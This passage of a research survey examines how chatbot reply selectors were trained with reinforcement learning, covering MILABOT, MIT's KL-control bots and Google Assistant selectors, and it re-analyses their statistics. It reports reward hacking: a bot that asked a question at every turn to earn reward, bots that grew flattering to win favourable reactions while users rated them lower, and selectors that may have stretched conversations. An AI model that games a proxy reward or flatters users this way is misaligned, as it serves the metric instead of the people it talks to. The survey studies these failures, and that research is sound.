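For comparison, the average score of all teams in the competition's semi-finals was 2.92, and that of the finalists was 3.31.

About 200 users scored each selector in the first test. The published counts for the second test conflict. The full account gives about 800 ratings in total but about 600 for each of the two selectors, and the short account by Serban and colleagues also gives about 600 each. The confidence intervals support about 600 each. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports a standard deviation of 1.5 for ratings across the competition, and with that spread an interval of ±0.12 requires about 600 users. The accounts also disagree about the third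 test, where the intervals fit about 300 users per selector. These figures add up to the roughly 3,000 users mentioned in the 2020 article.

All of the averages leave out users who gave no score. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) report in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* that users rated fewer than half of the conversations across the competition. Random assignment does not solve this, because a selector can affect which users stay to give a score. Suppose two selectors each have 100 users, of whom 60 would give 4 stars and 40 would give 1. Both would average 2.8 if every user gave a score. If half of the 1-star users of one selector leave without rating, its average rises to 3.25, a larger difference than any in the MILABOT tests. The results tables do not include the share of users who rated each selector, so readers cannot check whether something like this happened.

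### Did Q-learning win?

Serban and colleagues report that Q-learning AMT scored significantly higher than every other selector in the first test. Readers can roughly check the lead over the handwritten rule from the published intervals. Dividing each interval by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is 0.102 for Q-learning AMT and 0.112 for the rule. The difference in standard errors is then

z = (3.15 − 2.86) / √(0.102² + 0.112²) ≈ 1.9.

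This passes the team's one-tailed test, which requires a z of 1.64, but narrowly misses the 1.96 required by a two-tailed test. The team also picked the best of six selectors after seeing the scores, then compared it with the other five. A standard correction for five comparisons raises the one-tailed threshold to 2.33. At that threshold, the leads over Supervised AMT (2.4) and Supervised Learned Reward (2.8) remain significant, but the leads over the rule and the two REINFORCE selectors (between 1.9 and 2.0) do not.

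Q-learning AMT trailed REINFORCE by 0.14 in the second test and led by 0.03 in the third, and neither difference was significant. Averaged over all three tests, with more weight on the more precise differences, it trailed by 0.01, with a confidence interval of ±0.13. The tests therefore give no reason to prefer either selector overall.

The differences do vary between tests slightly more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04), so a change in the users may have contributed. Serban and colleagues suggest that the summer holidays brought more children to the first test, and that the adults who came later had higher expectations and less patience with mistakes. Such users might prefer REINFORCE's cautious replies. This is plausible, but REINFORCE had no lead in the third test, which took place entirely after school had started.

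Serban and colleagues included the handwritten rule only in the first test, where it tied with REINFORCE. In their short account, they compare REINFORCE's later scores of 3.06 and 3.03 with the other selectors' scores in the first test and call REINFORCE's substantially better. In their full account, they warn against comparing scores across tests because the users changed. They had also improved Initiatorbot and the profanity filter before the second test. The only evidence that reinforcement learning beat the rule therefore comes from one selector in one test, which had few users for such a comparison. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a two-tailed significance test needs about 420 users per selector for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.29.

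The opening question affected scores about as much as the choice of selector did. Q-learning AMT and REINFORCE together had an average score of 3.17 when Initiatorbot asked about animals, food or films, compared with 2.91 when it asked about news or politics. The researchers thought this was probably because many users were children or teenagers, judging by the transcripts.

### Why the learned reward did badly

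The reward model barely predicted users' scores. On conversations held out from training, its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a model that always guesses the average score, so it explained about 3 percent of the variance (1 − 0.96/0.99). The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

The main difficulty was the training data. Every turn inherited the score of the whole conversation, so a 30-turn conversation supplied 30 examples based on a single user rating. Serban and colleagues blamed the small amount of data and the many outside influences on the scores.

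Even the correlation of 0.19 probably overstates how useful the model was for choosing replies. Only nine of its 23 features differ between candidates and can affect the ranking, and one of those, the flag for priority replies, is always zero when the selector is in use, which leaves eight. Much of the model's accuracy could come from predicting that a user who has just said "what" is likely to give a low score, which does not help it choose a reply. This explanation is inferred from the list of features, and the team did not measure how well the model ranked candidates within a turn.

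The way the team trained the selector probably made this worse. A well-calibrated model that explains 3 percent of the variance makes predictions that differ from the average by only about 0.2 of a point. To match those predictions, the network had to compress its scores for good and bad replies into a narrow range, so small fitting errors could change which candidate came first. The squared error also counts mistakes about the user's mood as heavily as mistakes about the reply, although only mistakes about the reply affect the choice.

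Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward used the same reward model and did less badly, scoring 2.84 with users and −0.28 in the simulator. The difference may come from its sentiment rule, which set the reward to zero when the user's next message was negative. The reward model's predictions stay close to the average, so most other replies received nearly the same reward, and most of the difference in reward between good and bad replies came from the sentiment rule.

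### Noise or reward hacking?

Poor results from a learned reward can come from noise in the reward model as well as from the selector hacking the reward. If the model's errors were mostly noise, the replies it scored highest would resemble random choices. The simulated reward of −0.73, close to the −0.87 for random choice, fits that explanation. If the selector were hacking the reward, the chosen replies would share a feature that the model scores too highly. Length is an obvious candidate because the model adds a fixed amount for each extra word, along with a term for the square root of the length. Testing this would require the fitted weights and the lengths of the chosen replies.

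The users' scores cannot show whether hacking occurred. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking as ending up with less true reward than the selector one started from, here Supervised AMT. The drop from 2.80 to 2.74 has a confidence interval of about ±0.30, so the training may have lowered satisfaction, raised it or left it unchanged. The definition by Khalaf and colleagues requires results at several strengths of selection, and the team tested only one. Noise and an unsuitable training target are enough to explain the result without hacking.

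Some of the detailed results offer weak evidence of a specific fault. Users gave Supervised Learned Reward an average of 3.31 in conversations of fewer than ten messages and 2.19 in those of 20 to 39. Serban and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to keep users engaged or to remember the context, but each average comes from only 30 to 70 ratings. The selector also affects how long people talk, so users who reached 20 messages with one selector may differ from those who did so with another, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

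The estimate that REINFORCE was trained to maximise is a clearer case of a score that rose without a matching gain. REINFORCE beat Supervised AMT by 0.39 on that estimate but by only 0.06 with users. Because none of the rewards were negative, REINFORCE could raise the estimate by giving more probability to replies that the old selectors had often sent, whether or not they were good. This resembles overoptimisation, although the estimate was unreliable for all the selectors.

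### Safe replies and topical replies

REINFORCE and Q-learning AMT earned similar scores with different kinds of replies. REINFORCE strongly preferred Alicebot, whose replies are mostly safe and generic. Q-learning AMT chose Alicebot much less often and used Google search results and reader comments from the *Washington Post* more. In 347 turns of the simulated conversations, Q-learning AMT chose a stored fact where Supervised AMT would have chosen Alicebot. Such replies give the user more to respond to, but an irrelevant one can derail the conversation.

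Serban and colleagues call the first strategy risk averse and the second risk tolerant. They also cite the spread of the crowd labels, but this evidence is less convincing because the standard deviations, 1.37 for Q-learning AMT and 1.33 for REINFORCE, have overlapping confidence intervals. They suggest that Q-learning AMT could try risky replies in the simulator and learn to recover when one failed. But the simulator moved to a different recorded dialogue after every turn, so it gave the policy little chance to practise recovering from a particular mistake.

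The replies sent to users in the first test show the same contrast. Q-learning AMT's replies contained 1.98 noun phrases on average, compared with 1.45 for REINFORCE and 1.05 for the handwritten rule. They also shared the most words with the user's messages. Supervised AMT came second on both measures but scored lower than the rule, which was among the least topical, so staying on topic may not be why users gave Q-learning AMT higher scores.

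REINFORCE's training encouraged safe replies, because a reply earned nothing if the user's next message was negative, and bland replies rarely provoke anger, though they can be tiresome. REINFORCE had the longest conversations in the first test, which Serban and colleagues took as a sign that users found them engaging. They also noted that its users sent slightly more negative messages than users of Q-learning AMT did, and that the longer conversations might include people repeating a question, hoping for a better answer. The differences between the two selectors in conversation length and negative messages are both small enough that they could be due to chance.

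Researchers in the competition disagreed about how much such frustration matters. Venkatesh and colleagues, who worked on the competition at Amazon, examined a random sample of conversations and judged that frustration had a negligible effect on length. Shalyminov and colleagues, members of the rival Alana team, found that some extremely long conversations consisted of users "repeating themselves over and over", and removed the longest 5 percent of conversations from their training data. Frustration can have little effect on the length of a typical conversation and still account for many of the longest ones, which strongly influence the average. In Alana's data, length correlated only weakly with users' ratings, at 0.11.

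### What later Alexa Prize teams used

MILABOT's use of reinforcement learning was unusual. *Tartan* (2018), which describes a competitor from the following year, reports that most of the 2017 teams ranked replies by rules. Some continued to do so. Amazon's overview of the second competition, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), describes a chatbot called Iris that ranked news stories by how early the user's words appeared in the article and by the kinds of news the user preferred.

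Alana's developers replaced their linear classifier with a neural network and trained one version on user ratings and another on conversation length. To test them, Shalyminov and colleagues collected 24,982 replies that users had answered with praise, such as "that was interesting", and paired each with a random reply from the data. With 500,000 training examples each, the version trained on ratings picked the praised reply 85 percent of the time and the version trained on length 82 percent. The handwritten formula picked it 48 percent of the time, about the same as chance. When trained on more conversations, including unrated ones, the length version reached 87 percent.

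These results suggest that noisy scores for whole conversations can be useful if there are enough of them. Alana's team had more than 100,000 rated conversations, over twenty times as many as MILABOT's team had. But a random reply is easier to reject than a rival candidate written for the same message, and praise for one reply is weak evidence about the rest of the conversation. The test was also offline, so it does not show that users would have preferred the replies either version selected.

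The strongest later result with users came from labels for individual replies. *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation* (Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker, 2023) describes a selector for Athena, a chatbot that competed in several rounds. For 2,094 sets of candidates from real conversations, the researchers and their lab-mates marked the replies they would say next, if any. They then trained BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, to predict these choices. In 71 percent of 89 test cases, BERT's top choice was a reply that people had marked, compared with 56 percent for a handwritten rule meant to keep the conversation on topic.

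Harrison and colleagues then compared the two in 6,358 live conversations. The average rating rose from 3.64 with the rule to 3.77 with the trained selector, and the average length rose from 15 to 25 turns. Both differences were statistically significant. The gain in length may be partly an artefact, because the researchers counted a conversation for the trained selector only if the selector had chosen at least one reply, which is more likely in a longer conversation. This could also affect the ratings, though probably less.

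Supervised AMT had also learned from nearly 200,000 labels for single replies, but it did not beat a rule. Athena's selector started from a much stronger language model, and its annotators were researchers who knew the system and chose directly among competing candidates. Athena's handwritten rule was also different, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helped. It does show that labels for single replies can improve a selector in live use, even though they leave out the rest of the conversation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) describes a similar approach, in which annotators judged several candidates for the same turn because randomly chosen replies only approximate bad ones.

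Harrison and colleagues also tested selectors that other researchers had trained on different data. One, trained to predict upvotes on Reddit, chose a reply that people had marked in only 29 percent of cases. Another, called FED, scores a reply by how likely it makes a follow-up such as "Wow that is really interesting". On average, its scores for interest and engagement were lower for the replies that people preferred. Selecting for those scores would have made Athena worse even without hard optimisation.

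## Rewards read from users' reactions: the MIT neural.chat experiments

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed most of the reward from how users reacted during the chat, whereas MILABOT's reward model estimated the quality of each reply from one score at the end of the conversation. Natasha Jaques and colleagues first described the MIT method in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with more data, found that the trained chatbots drew warmer reactions but lower ratings than the language model they started from.

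### Turning a reaction into a number

The team put more than 40 chatbots on a website where people could chat with them and click an arrow to vote a reply up or down. The bots had learned from film dialogue and Reddit conversations and wrote their replies word by word. The 2019 training data consisted of 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's reply.

The reward was a weighted sum of several measurements. One was a sentiment score, based on the emojis a program predicted would suit the user's message. Another counted laughter, such as "ha" or "lol". The reward also rose when the user typed more words, the conversation lasted longer, the reply was more similar to the user's message, or the bot asked a question. The weights were similar, and the largest, about 16 percent, was for the bot's questions.

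Some of these measurements are crude. A reply earned 0.5 for containing a question word such as "how" and another 0.5 for a question mark, whether or not the question made sense. To spread credit for conversation length across the replies, the formula gave reply n in a conversation of N turns a reward of γ^(N−n) · N. With a discount factor γ of 0.5 and ten turns, the ninth reply earns 5 and the first about 0.02, so the last replies before the user leaves get the most credit. Unlike the other rewards, the question reward depends only on what the bot writes.

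The new bots learned only from recorded conversations and did not talk to users until training was over. Jaques and colleagues wanted to test a bot before releasing it, because people sometimes teach online chatbots abusive language. Training on a fixed set of recordings is called offline or batch reinforcement learning, and ordinary Q-learning works badly in this setting.

### Why Q-learning overestimates on fixed data

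In these experiments, an action was the next word of a reply, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. With at most 30 words per reply, the 2019 recordings held no more than 427,000 word choices, or about 21 per vocabulary word even if the context made no difference. The value network therefore had to guess the value of most words in most contexts. The guesses cause trouble in several steps:

1. The network assigns a value to every word that could come next. Suppose a common word has a true value of 0.5, which the network estimates correctly from many examples. A strange word that never appears in this context has a true value of 0, but the network puts it at 1.2.
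2. Q-learning looks for the highest estimate. A word can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the network has overrated it, and large errors are most likely where data is scarce. Here the strange word wins.
3. The winning estimate becomes part of the training target for the word before it. With a reward of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.5, the target is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, when it should be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The earlier word now looks too good as well, and the error spreads backwards.
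4. A bot that was still talking to users would try the strange word, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate. A fixed set of recordings contains no such reaction, so the estimate stays high.

This happens even when the errors average zero. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider m actions with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average excess grows without limit as actions are added. It is about 1.9 standard deviations for the 22 candidates MILABOT could have and about 4 for 20,000 words. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, simulated actions that were all equally good and measured a larger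 bias with 80 actions than with 20.

With fixed data, overestimation raises some actions' values more than others, which can change their ranking. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying fault extrapolation error, in which the network gives unrealistic values to actions missing from its data. They trained two copies of an algorithm on identical data to control a simulated hopping robot. One copy collected the data as it learned, and the other, which only received the data, did much worse in every trial. When they supplied only recordings of an expert, the algorithm soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken.

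### Staying close to a language model

The MIT team's main remedy was KL-control, which penalises the bot for moving away from a language model trained earlier on ordinary dialogue. They call this model the prior. Writing π for the bot being trained and p for the prior, training maximises

expected reward / c − KL(π ‖ p),

where c sets how much the reward counts. In 2020 the team used c = 2. For a single word a after the history h, this amounts to maximising

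r / c + log p(a | h) − log π(a | h).

The middle term favours words to which the prior gives a high probability. If the prior gives one word a probability of 0.1 and another 0.0001, their logarithms differ by 6.9, so with c = 2 the unlikely word needs 13.8 more reward to make up the difference. The last term rewards variety, because it is larger when the bot spreads its probability over several words. If only the immediate reward mattered, the best policy would multiply each word's prior probability by exp(r / c) and rescale the results to add up to one. With c = 2, an extra reward of 1 would then raise a word's odds by about 65 percent.

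In one version of the method, called Ψ-learning, the prior also softens the maximum in step 2. The training target uses

log Σ p(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a))

in place of the highest Q. Suppose the prior gives the common word from the example a probability of 0.999 and the strange one 0.001. The result is 0.501, close to the correct 0.5, where the ordinary maximum gives 1.2.

The team also made the estimates pessimistic by running the network five times with dropout and keeping the lowest estimate. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network, so repeated passes over the same input give different answers. Five passes might give estimates between 0.48 and 0.52 for the common word and between −0.4 and 1.2 for the strange one. The system would then choose the common word, because its lowest estimate is 0.48 and the strange word's is −0.4. This helps only when the estimates vary between passes,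 so it doesn't correct an estimate that is wrong but stable.

### The question exploit

The team's version without KL-control, Batch Q, asked a question at every turn and used all 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks) it was allowed. Much of the text was close to nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?". The constant questions seem to be reward hacking, since each one earned reward without improving the chat. The broken grammar looks more like extrapolation error, because nothing in the reward favoured it and the recordings did not contain such phrases.

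In the 2019 evaluation, 90 crowdworkers chatted with the bots and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so totals range from 5 to 35. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings to bots trained on 45,179 exchanges from a simpler starting model. The last two columns show users' votes and the reactions counted in the reward, both relative to the average bot.

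| Version | Rating, 2019 | Rating, 2020 | Votes, 2020 | Reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Batch Q with the dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
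| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The best KL-control version beat Batch Q by about three points in both years. The 2019 total for Batch Q is probably a misprint, because its five ratings add up to 10.92, but correcting it would widen the gap. Pessimism alone made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the prior.

According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty only limits how far the model can go in pursuing the proxy reward and "does not repair the proxy itself." Such penalties are common in RLHF, though some recent large-scale training of reasoning models leaves them out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that when the reward is faulty, a weaker penalty lets the policy exploit the errors again.

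### Why selecting word by word failed

DBCQ, the lowest-rated version in 2019, adapts Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to remedy extrapolation error. It selects each word of the reply by drawing several candidates from the prior and keeping the one with the highest Q-value. Since every candidate comes from the prior, the bot should never produce anything the prior would not. Fujimoto approved the adaptation, and the team gave DBCQ the same prior and dropout minimum as its own method.

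DBCQ, however, selects single words, whereas MILABOT selected whole replies. Even when MILABOT's selector made a mistake, the user got a sentence that a single response model had produced. DBCQ can assemble an implausible sentence that no model would have written, even though each word may be plausible in its position. Choosing among ten candidates can make any one of them at most ten times as likely as before. That limit applies to the whole reply when the candidates are replies, but to each position when they are words, so a ten-word reply can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the prior.

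DBCQ's Q-values were also unreliable. Jaques and colleagues explain that the prior limits which words DBCQ can draw but does not affect the values the network assigns them. During training, the network moved away from the prior, and its estimates for ordinary language became unrealistic. In the 2020 ratings, DBCQ had the lowest fluency of any version (1.49) and the highest diversity of any trained with reinforcement learning (3.22), as one would expect if errors in the estimates determined its word choices.

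The team offered another possible reason. The original BCQ slightly adjusts each sampled action, which is possible for the angle of a robot's joint but not for a word, so DBCQ had to omit this step. Other results make this explanation less likely. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjustments from BCQ and matched or beat earlier methods on simulated control tasks. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that a different version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed the other offline methods tested on Atari games. But those games offer only a handful of actions, and the next move can often make up for a poor one, whereas one wrong word can spoil a sentence. Ghasemipour and colleagues add that drawing more candidates raises the chance of including one that the network badly overrates.

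### Warmer reactions, lower ratings

*Way Off-Policy* reports in a footnote that the trained bots were not rated higher than the prior. The scores appeared only in the 2020 appendix, where the prior scored 18.59 and the best trained bot 14.67. In the 2020 experiment, users rated the Ψ-learning bot 4.7 points below the prior, with a confidence interval of about ±2.5, yet it drew the most favourable reactions of any version. In 2019, too, the KL-control version whose users typed the most was not the one they rated highest.

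A sample conversation suggests how a user's reactions can differ from their rating of the conversation. The KL-control bot answers a greeting by wishing the user a great day, and the user thanks it for being sweet. A sentiment program scores those thanks as a success. The bot then says that it is excited, and excited to meet new people. Jaques and colleagues noticed that training had made the bots more polite, cheerful and supportive, especially those rewarded for laughter. The prior does little to prevent this, since compliments are ordinary language.

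This counts as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if the ratings are taken as true quality, because the trained bots were rated lower than the model they started from. But the definition applies regardless of why quality fell, and a flawed reward was not the only cause. In 2020, 30 percent of the reward was for avoiding repetition, yet the trained bots repeated themselves more than the prior did, so they were failing at part of what they had been trained to do. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the bots to settle on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

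### Which reactions were worth rewarding

The team also trained bots on one reward at a time, all with KL-control, Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum. These are their total ratings:

| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Bot asks a question | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
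| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Little repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Bot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 |

In 2019, the bot trained on user sentiment ranked first, and the one trained on manual votes ranked near the bottom. The team attributes this to people voting too rarely to provide much training data, while every message has a sentiment. That is reasonable, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. Sentiment led votes by 2.4 points in 2019, with an interval of about ±2.2, and the comparison uses the best-scoring of eight bots. In 2020, votes scored slightly higher than sentiment. Jaques and colleagues still describe sentiment as giving the highest-quality bot, based on quality scores of 2.60 for sentiment and 2.53 for votes, each with an interval of about half a point.

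A reward for asking questions produced one of the better bots in 2019, although the same reward had contributed to the nonsense from Batch Q. The damage from a crude proxy therefore depends heavily on how freely training can optimize it.

The team's main change to the reward in 2020 was to check it against users' votes first. They computed 30 candidate measurements and found eight that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, part of the 2019 reward, was not among them. The eight included the two measures of repetition, which together produced the highest-rated bot.

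The bot rewarded for its own positive sentiment shows a weakness in this check. Sentiment passed because the cheerful replies in the recordings had received more upvotes. The bot trained on sentiment alone did become more cheerful, and its users reacted more favourably than those of any other single-reward bot, but they also gave it the lowest total rating of the eight bots and the lowest score for diversity. A measurement can separate good replies from bad ones in existing conversations and still make a poor reward, because a bot trained to maximise it produces far more of the measured quality than the recordings contained.

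Later researchers have found reactions hard to use for other reasons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may like an answer but never copy it, so a missing reaction does not imply dislike, and that some replies invite more reactions than others regardless of quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained language models on feedback found in users' follow-up messages. This training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

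Courtesy is a particular problem for a reward based on sentiment, because a user who has given up may still say thank you. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean, trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the answer, and adding verified outcomes where they exist, which they seldom do in open-ended chat.

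## Value-based selection after MILABOT: clustered replies, Google Assistant and expert language models

MILABOT's selector compared a different set of replies at every turn. Most Q-learning systems avoid this difficulty by choosing from a fixed list of actions, such as the moves of a game controller, with one network output for each. The changing set also complicates training, because the Q-learning target includes the value of the best reply at the next turn, so the developers have to know which replies will be available then.

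Later developers dealt with this either by using a fixed list of candidate replies or by recording the candidates offered at each turn. Both methods make Q-learning workable, but they don't guarantee that looking ahead works better than sending the best immediate reply.

### Sorting replies into 100 clusters

*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gave the selector a fixed list of choices by grouping sentences into 100 clusters. Sentences whose word embeddings had similar averages went into the same cluster, so one cluster is mostly about food and another about pets. The selector chooses a cluster, and the system sends the candidate that belongs to it, or picks one at random if several do.

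Sentences in the same cluster therefore get the same value, even if only one of them answers the user. The pets cluster, for example, contains both "i have dogs and cats" and a sentence beginning "sadly, no". With 20 candidates and equally common clusters, the right reply would share its cluster with at least one wrong reply on about 17 percent of turns (1 − 0.99¹⁹).

The researchers trained on 17,877 written conversations between people. At each turn, the candidates were the person's actual reply and 19 random sentences. The reward was +1 for choosing the actual reply and −1 for choosing any other candidate, so nobody had to label anything.

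MILABOT's developers used "ensemble" for its many response models, which write candidates for one selector to choose from. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used the word for their 100 selectors, which were each trained on a different group of similar conversations and all chose from the same candidates. Another network predicted the total reward of the dialogue each selector was producing, and the system followed the selector with the highest prediction.

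On 999 new conversations, the ensemble picked the real reply on 32 percent of turns, compared with 8 percent for a single selector trained on all the data and 5 percent for random choice. Fifteen judges, whose opinions were not used in the reward, also preferred the ensemble's dialogues to the single selector's, although they read finished dialogues and did not chat with the system.

The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit from considering future rewards. The other speaker's lines were fixed by the recorded conversation, whatever the selector sent, and the next real reply was always among the candidates. A choice could affect later rewards only by changing the history the selector read. The ensemble's advantage probably came from specialisation, but the experiment did not include a version that ignored future rewards for comparison.

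### Google Assistant: learning from the candidates on offer

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) kept the changing candidate replies and recorded them. Their Google Assistant chatbot talks about animals and starts when a user asks something like "how does a lion sound?". Content providers, which correspond to MILABOT's response models, propose facts, sounds, quizzes and questions. Some fill in templates, and others quote published text and name its source.

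The selector builds each reply from one to four utterances. When a user agrees to hear a penguin, for example, it might choose "Great", then the penguin sound, then a question about which animal to hear next. After each choice, the providers propose up to 30 new candidates that take the unfinished reply into account. A separate model then merges the chosen utterances into fluent text. MILABOT's selector could only send one complete candidate, so it could not follow a fact from one response model with a question from another.

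The scoring network takes two lists of numbers as input. The first represents the state and combines a summary of the conversation, an embedding of the user's last message and a few details, such as the turn number. The summary comes from a language model that the team had already trained to predict ratings, either a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text in order, or a transformer, which relates all parts of the text to one another. The second list is an embedding of the candidate reply. Three layers of 1,024 units turn these inputs into a single Q-value. Because the candidate is an input, the network can score sentences that never appeared in training.

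The reward came from about a dozen evaluators, who held some 20,000 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. They rated utterances from −3 to 7, with negative ratings for any that ignored a question, did not fit the context or repeated earlier content. Q-learning used the roughly 150,000 ratings of utterances the chatbot had sent. The older supervised selector, which predicts the immediate rating, could also learn from rejected candidates, so it had about 1.5 million ratings.

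For every utterance sent, the training data include the candidates that the providers offered next. The Q-learning target has the same form as in MILABOT's simulator, but the best next reply comes from those recorded candidates instead of from an unrelated dialogue.

Suppose an utterance earns a reward of 4 and the best next candidate is worth 10, except that half the time a provider also offers a quiz worth 14. With γ = 0.95, the target is 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5 without the quiz and 4 + 0.95 × 14 = 17.3 with it. Training moves the estimate towards the average, 15.4, so the quiz counts in proportion to how often it is available. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues had shown in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) that Q-learning with sampled sets of actions is sound.

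Using real candidates also limits the overestimation that affected the MIT chatbots, because the maximum is taken over at most 30 sentences. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained selectors that searched the entire embedding space for the highest-value point. They expected this method to overestimate because no provider might be able to write a sentence matching that point. They also tried conservative Q-learning, which holds down the values of replies that the earlier selector rarely sent.

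### What users and raters preferred

In December 2021 and January 2022, the team ran an A/B test comparing eight Q-learning selectors with the supervised transformer, which served as the control. The percentages below are changes relative to the control. The rater scores come from an earlier test in which evaluators held 200 conversations with each selector and rated the overall experience, again from −3 to 7.

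| Selector | γ | Rater score | Length | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer (control) | – | 5.67 | – | – | – |
| Recorded candidates, RNN | 0.95 | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |
| Recorded candidates, transformer | 0.95 | 5.71 | +23% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| Recorded candidates, RNN, conservative | 0.9 | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% |
| Recorded candidates, transformer, conservative | 0.9 | 5.58 | +19% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
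| Whole embedding space, RNN | 0.9 | 6.04 | +14% | −20% | +1% |
| Whole embedding space, transformer | 0.9 | 5.86 | +18% | +6.8% | −14% |
| Whole embedding space, transformer, conservative | 0.9 | 5.46 | +8.9% | +5.8% | +15% |
| Language model and Q-function trained together, conservative | 0.8 | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% |

The RNN selector trained on recorded candidates had the largest gain in conversation length, and Google deployed it. Its users said things like "thank you" 32 percent more often and things like "stop" 18 percent less often. Such remarks were much rarer than other responses, and Cohen and colleagues do not report the number of users or confidence intervals, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

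The feedback figures also appear to be counts instead of rates. Cooperative answers to the deployed selector's questions rose by 8 percent, even though the share of its questions that received one fell by 9.5 percent. If the feedback figures are counts too, the 32 percent rise in thanks is about what conversations that are 30 percent longer would produce. The drop in negative feedback is more persuasive, since longer conversations give users more chances to complain.

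Uncooperative answers, such as "no" when the chatbot offered another animal, rose by 112 percent. Together, the published changes imply that these answers went from roughly a tenth of the total to about a fifth. Cohen and colleagues argue that the selector was taking worthwhile risks to find out what users wanted. In their example, after a user turns down an offer, the selector asks which animal to talk about next, while the supervised chatbot goes back to animal sounds. A reward that penalised every "no" would have discouraged such questions.

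The raters' scores were nearly the opposite of the length results. Raters gave the deployed selector the lowest score and gave the highest to the only one that shortened conversations. Across the eight Q-learning selectors, the rank correlation between rater score and conversation length is −0.74. Cohen and colleagues suggest that raters judge one reply at a time and continue through awkward moments that would make a user leave. User feedback supports this in one case, since users complained most about the selector that raters scored highest. But the conservative RNN selector did well with raters and drew the most positive feedback, while barely lengthening conversations. The team might have deployed it if they had chosen by either of those measures.

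Conversation length is also not fully independent of the training reward. Suitable utterances earn positive ratings, so a longer conversation usually has a higher return. Suppose a fact rated 6 ends the conversation, while a question rated 3 leads to four more utterances rated 5. With γ = 0.95, the question has a return of 20.6 and the fact 6. Training can therefore teach the selector to keep a conversation going even if users don't enjoy it more. The chatbot also ended a conversation when the selector's best score was below a cutoff, so a selector could have had longer conversations because its scores fell below the cutoff less often.

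The experiment suggests that looking ahead helped, but it does not isolate the effect, because the deployed selector also differed from the control in its language model, training data and scoring network. In the best-matched comparison, between the two transformer selectors without conservative training or the embedding search, looking ahead came with 23 percent longer conversations but also 8.6 percent more negative feedback. A selector with the same Q-network and a discount factor of zero would have been a better control.

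### Expert language models

Google researchers also tried using a fixed set of language models without fixing the sentences each could produce. In *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022) trained a general language model and nine variants, called experts. Six expressed a sentiment or emotion, such as joy or anger. The others asked questions, matched the user's mood or avoided repetition. The experts share most of their network, so adding one means training only a small new part.

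Each expert proposes a reply, and the selector chooses an expert based on the conversation and all the proposals. Training the experts involves no planning, since each only has to show its trait in the next reply. Planning is left to the selector, whose reward combines the sentiment of the user's next message with its improvement over the sentiment of earlier messages.

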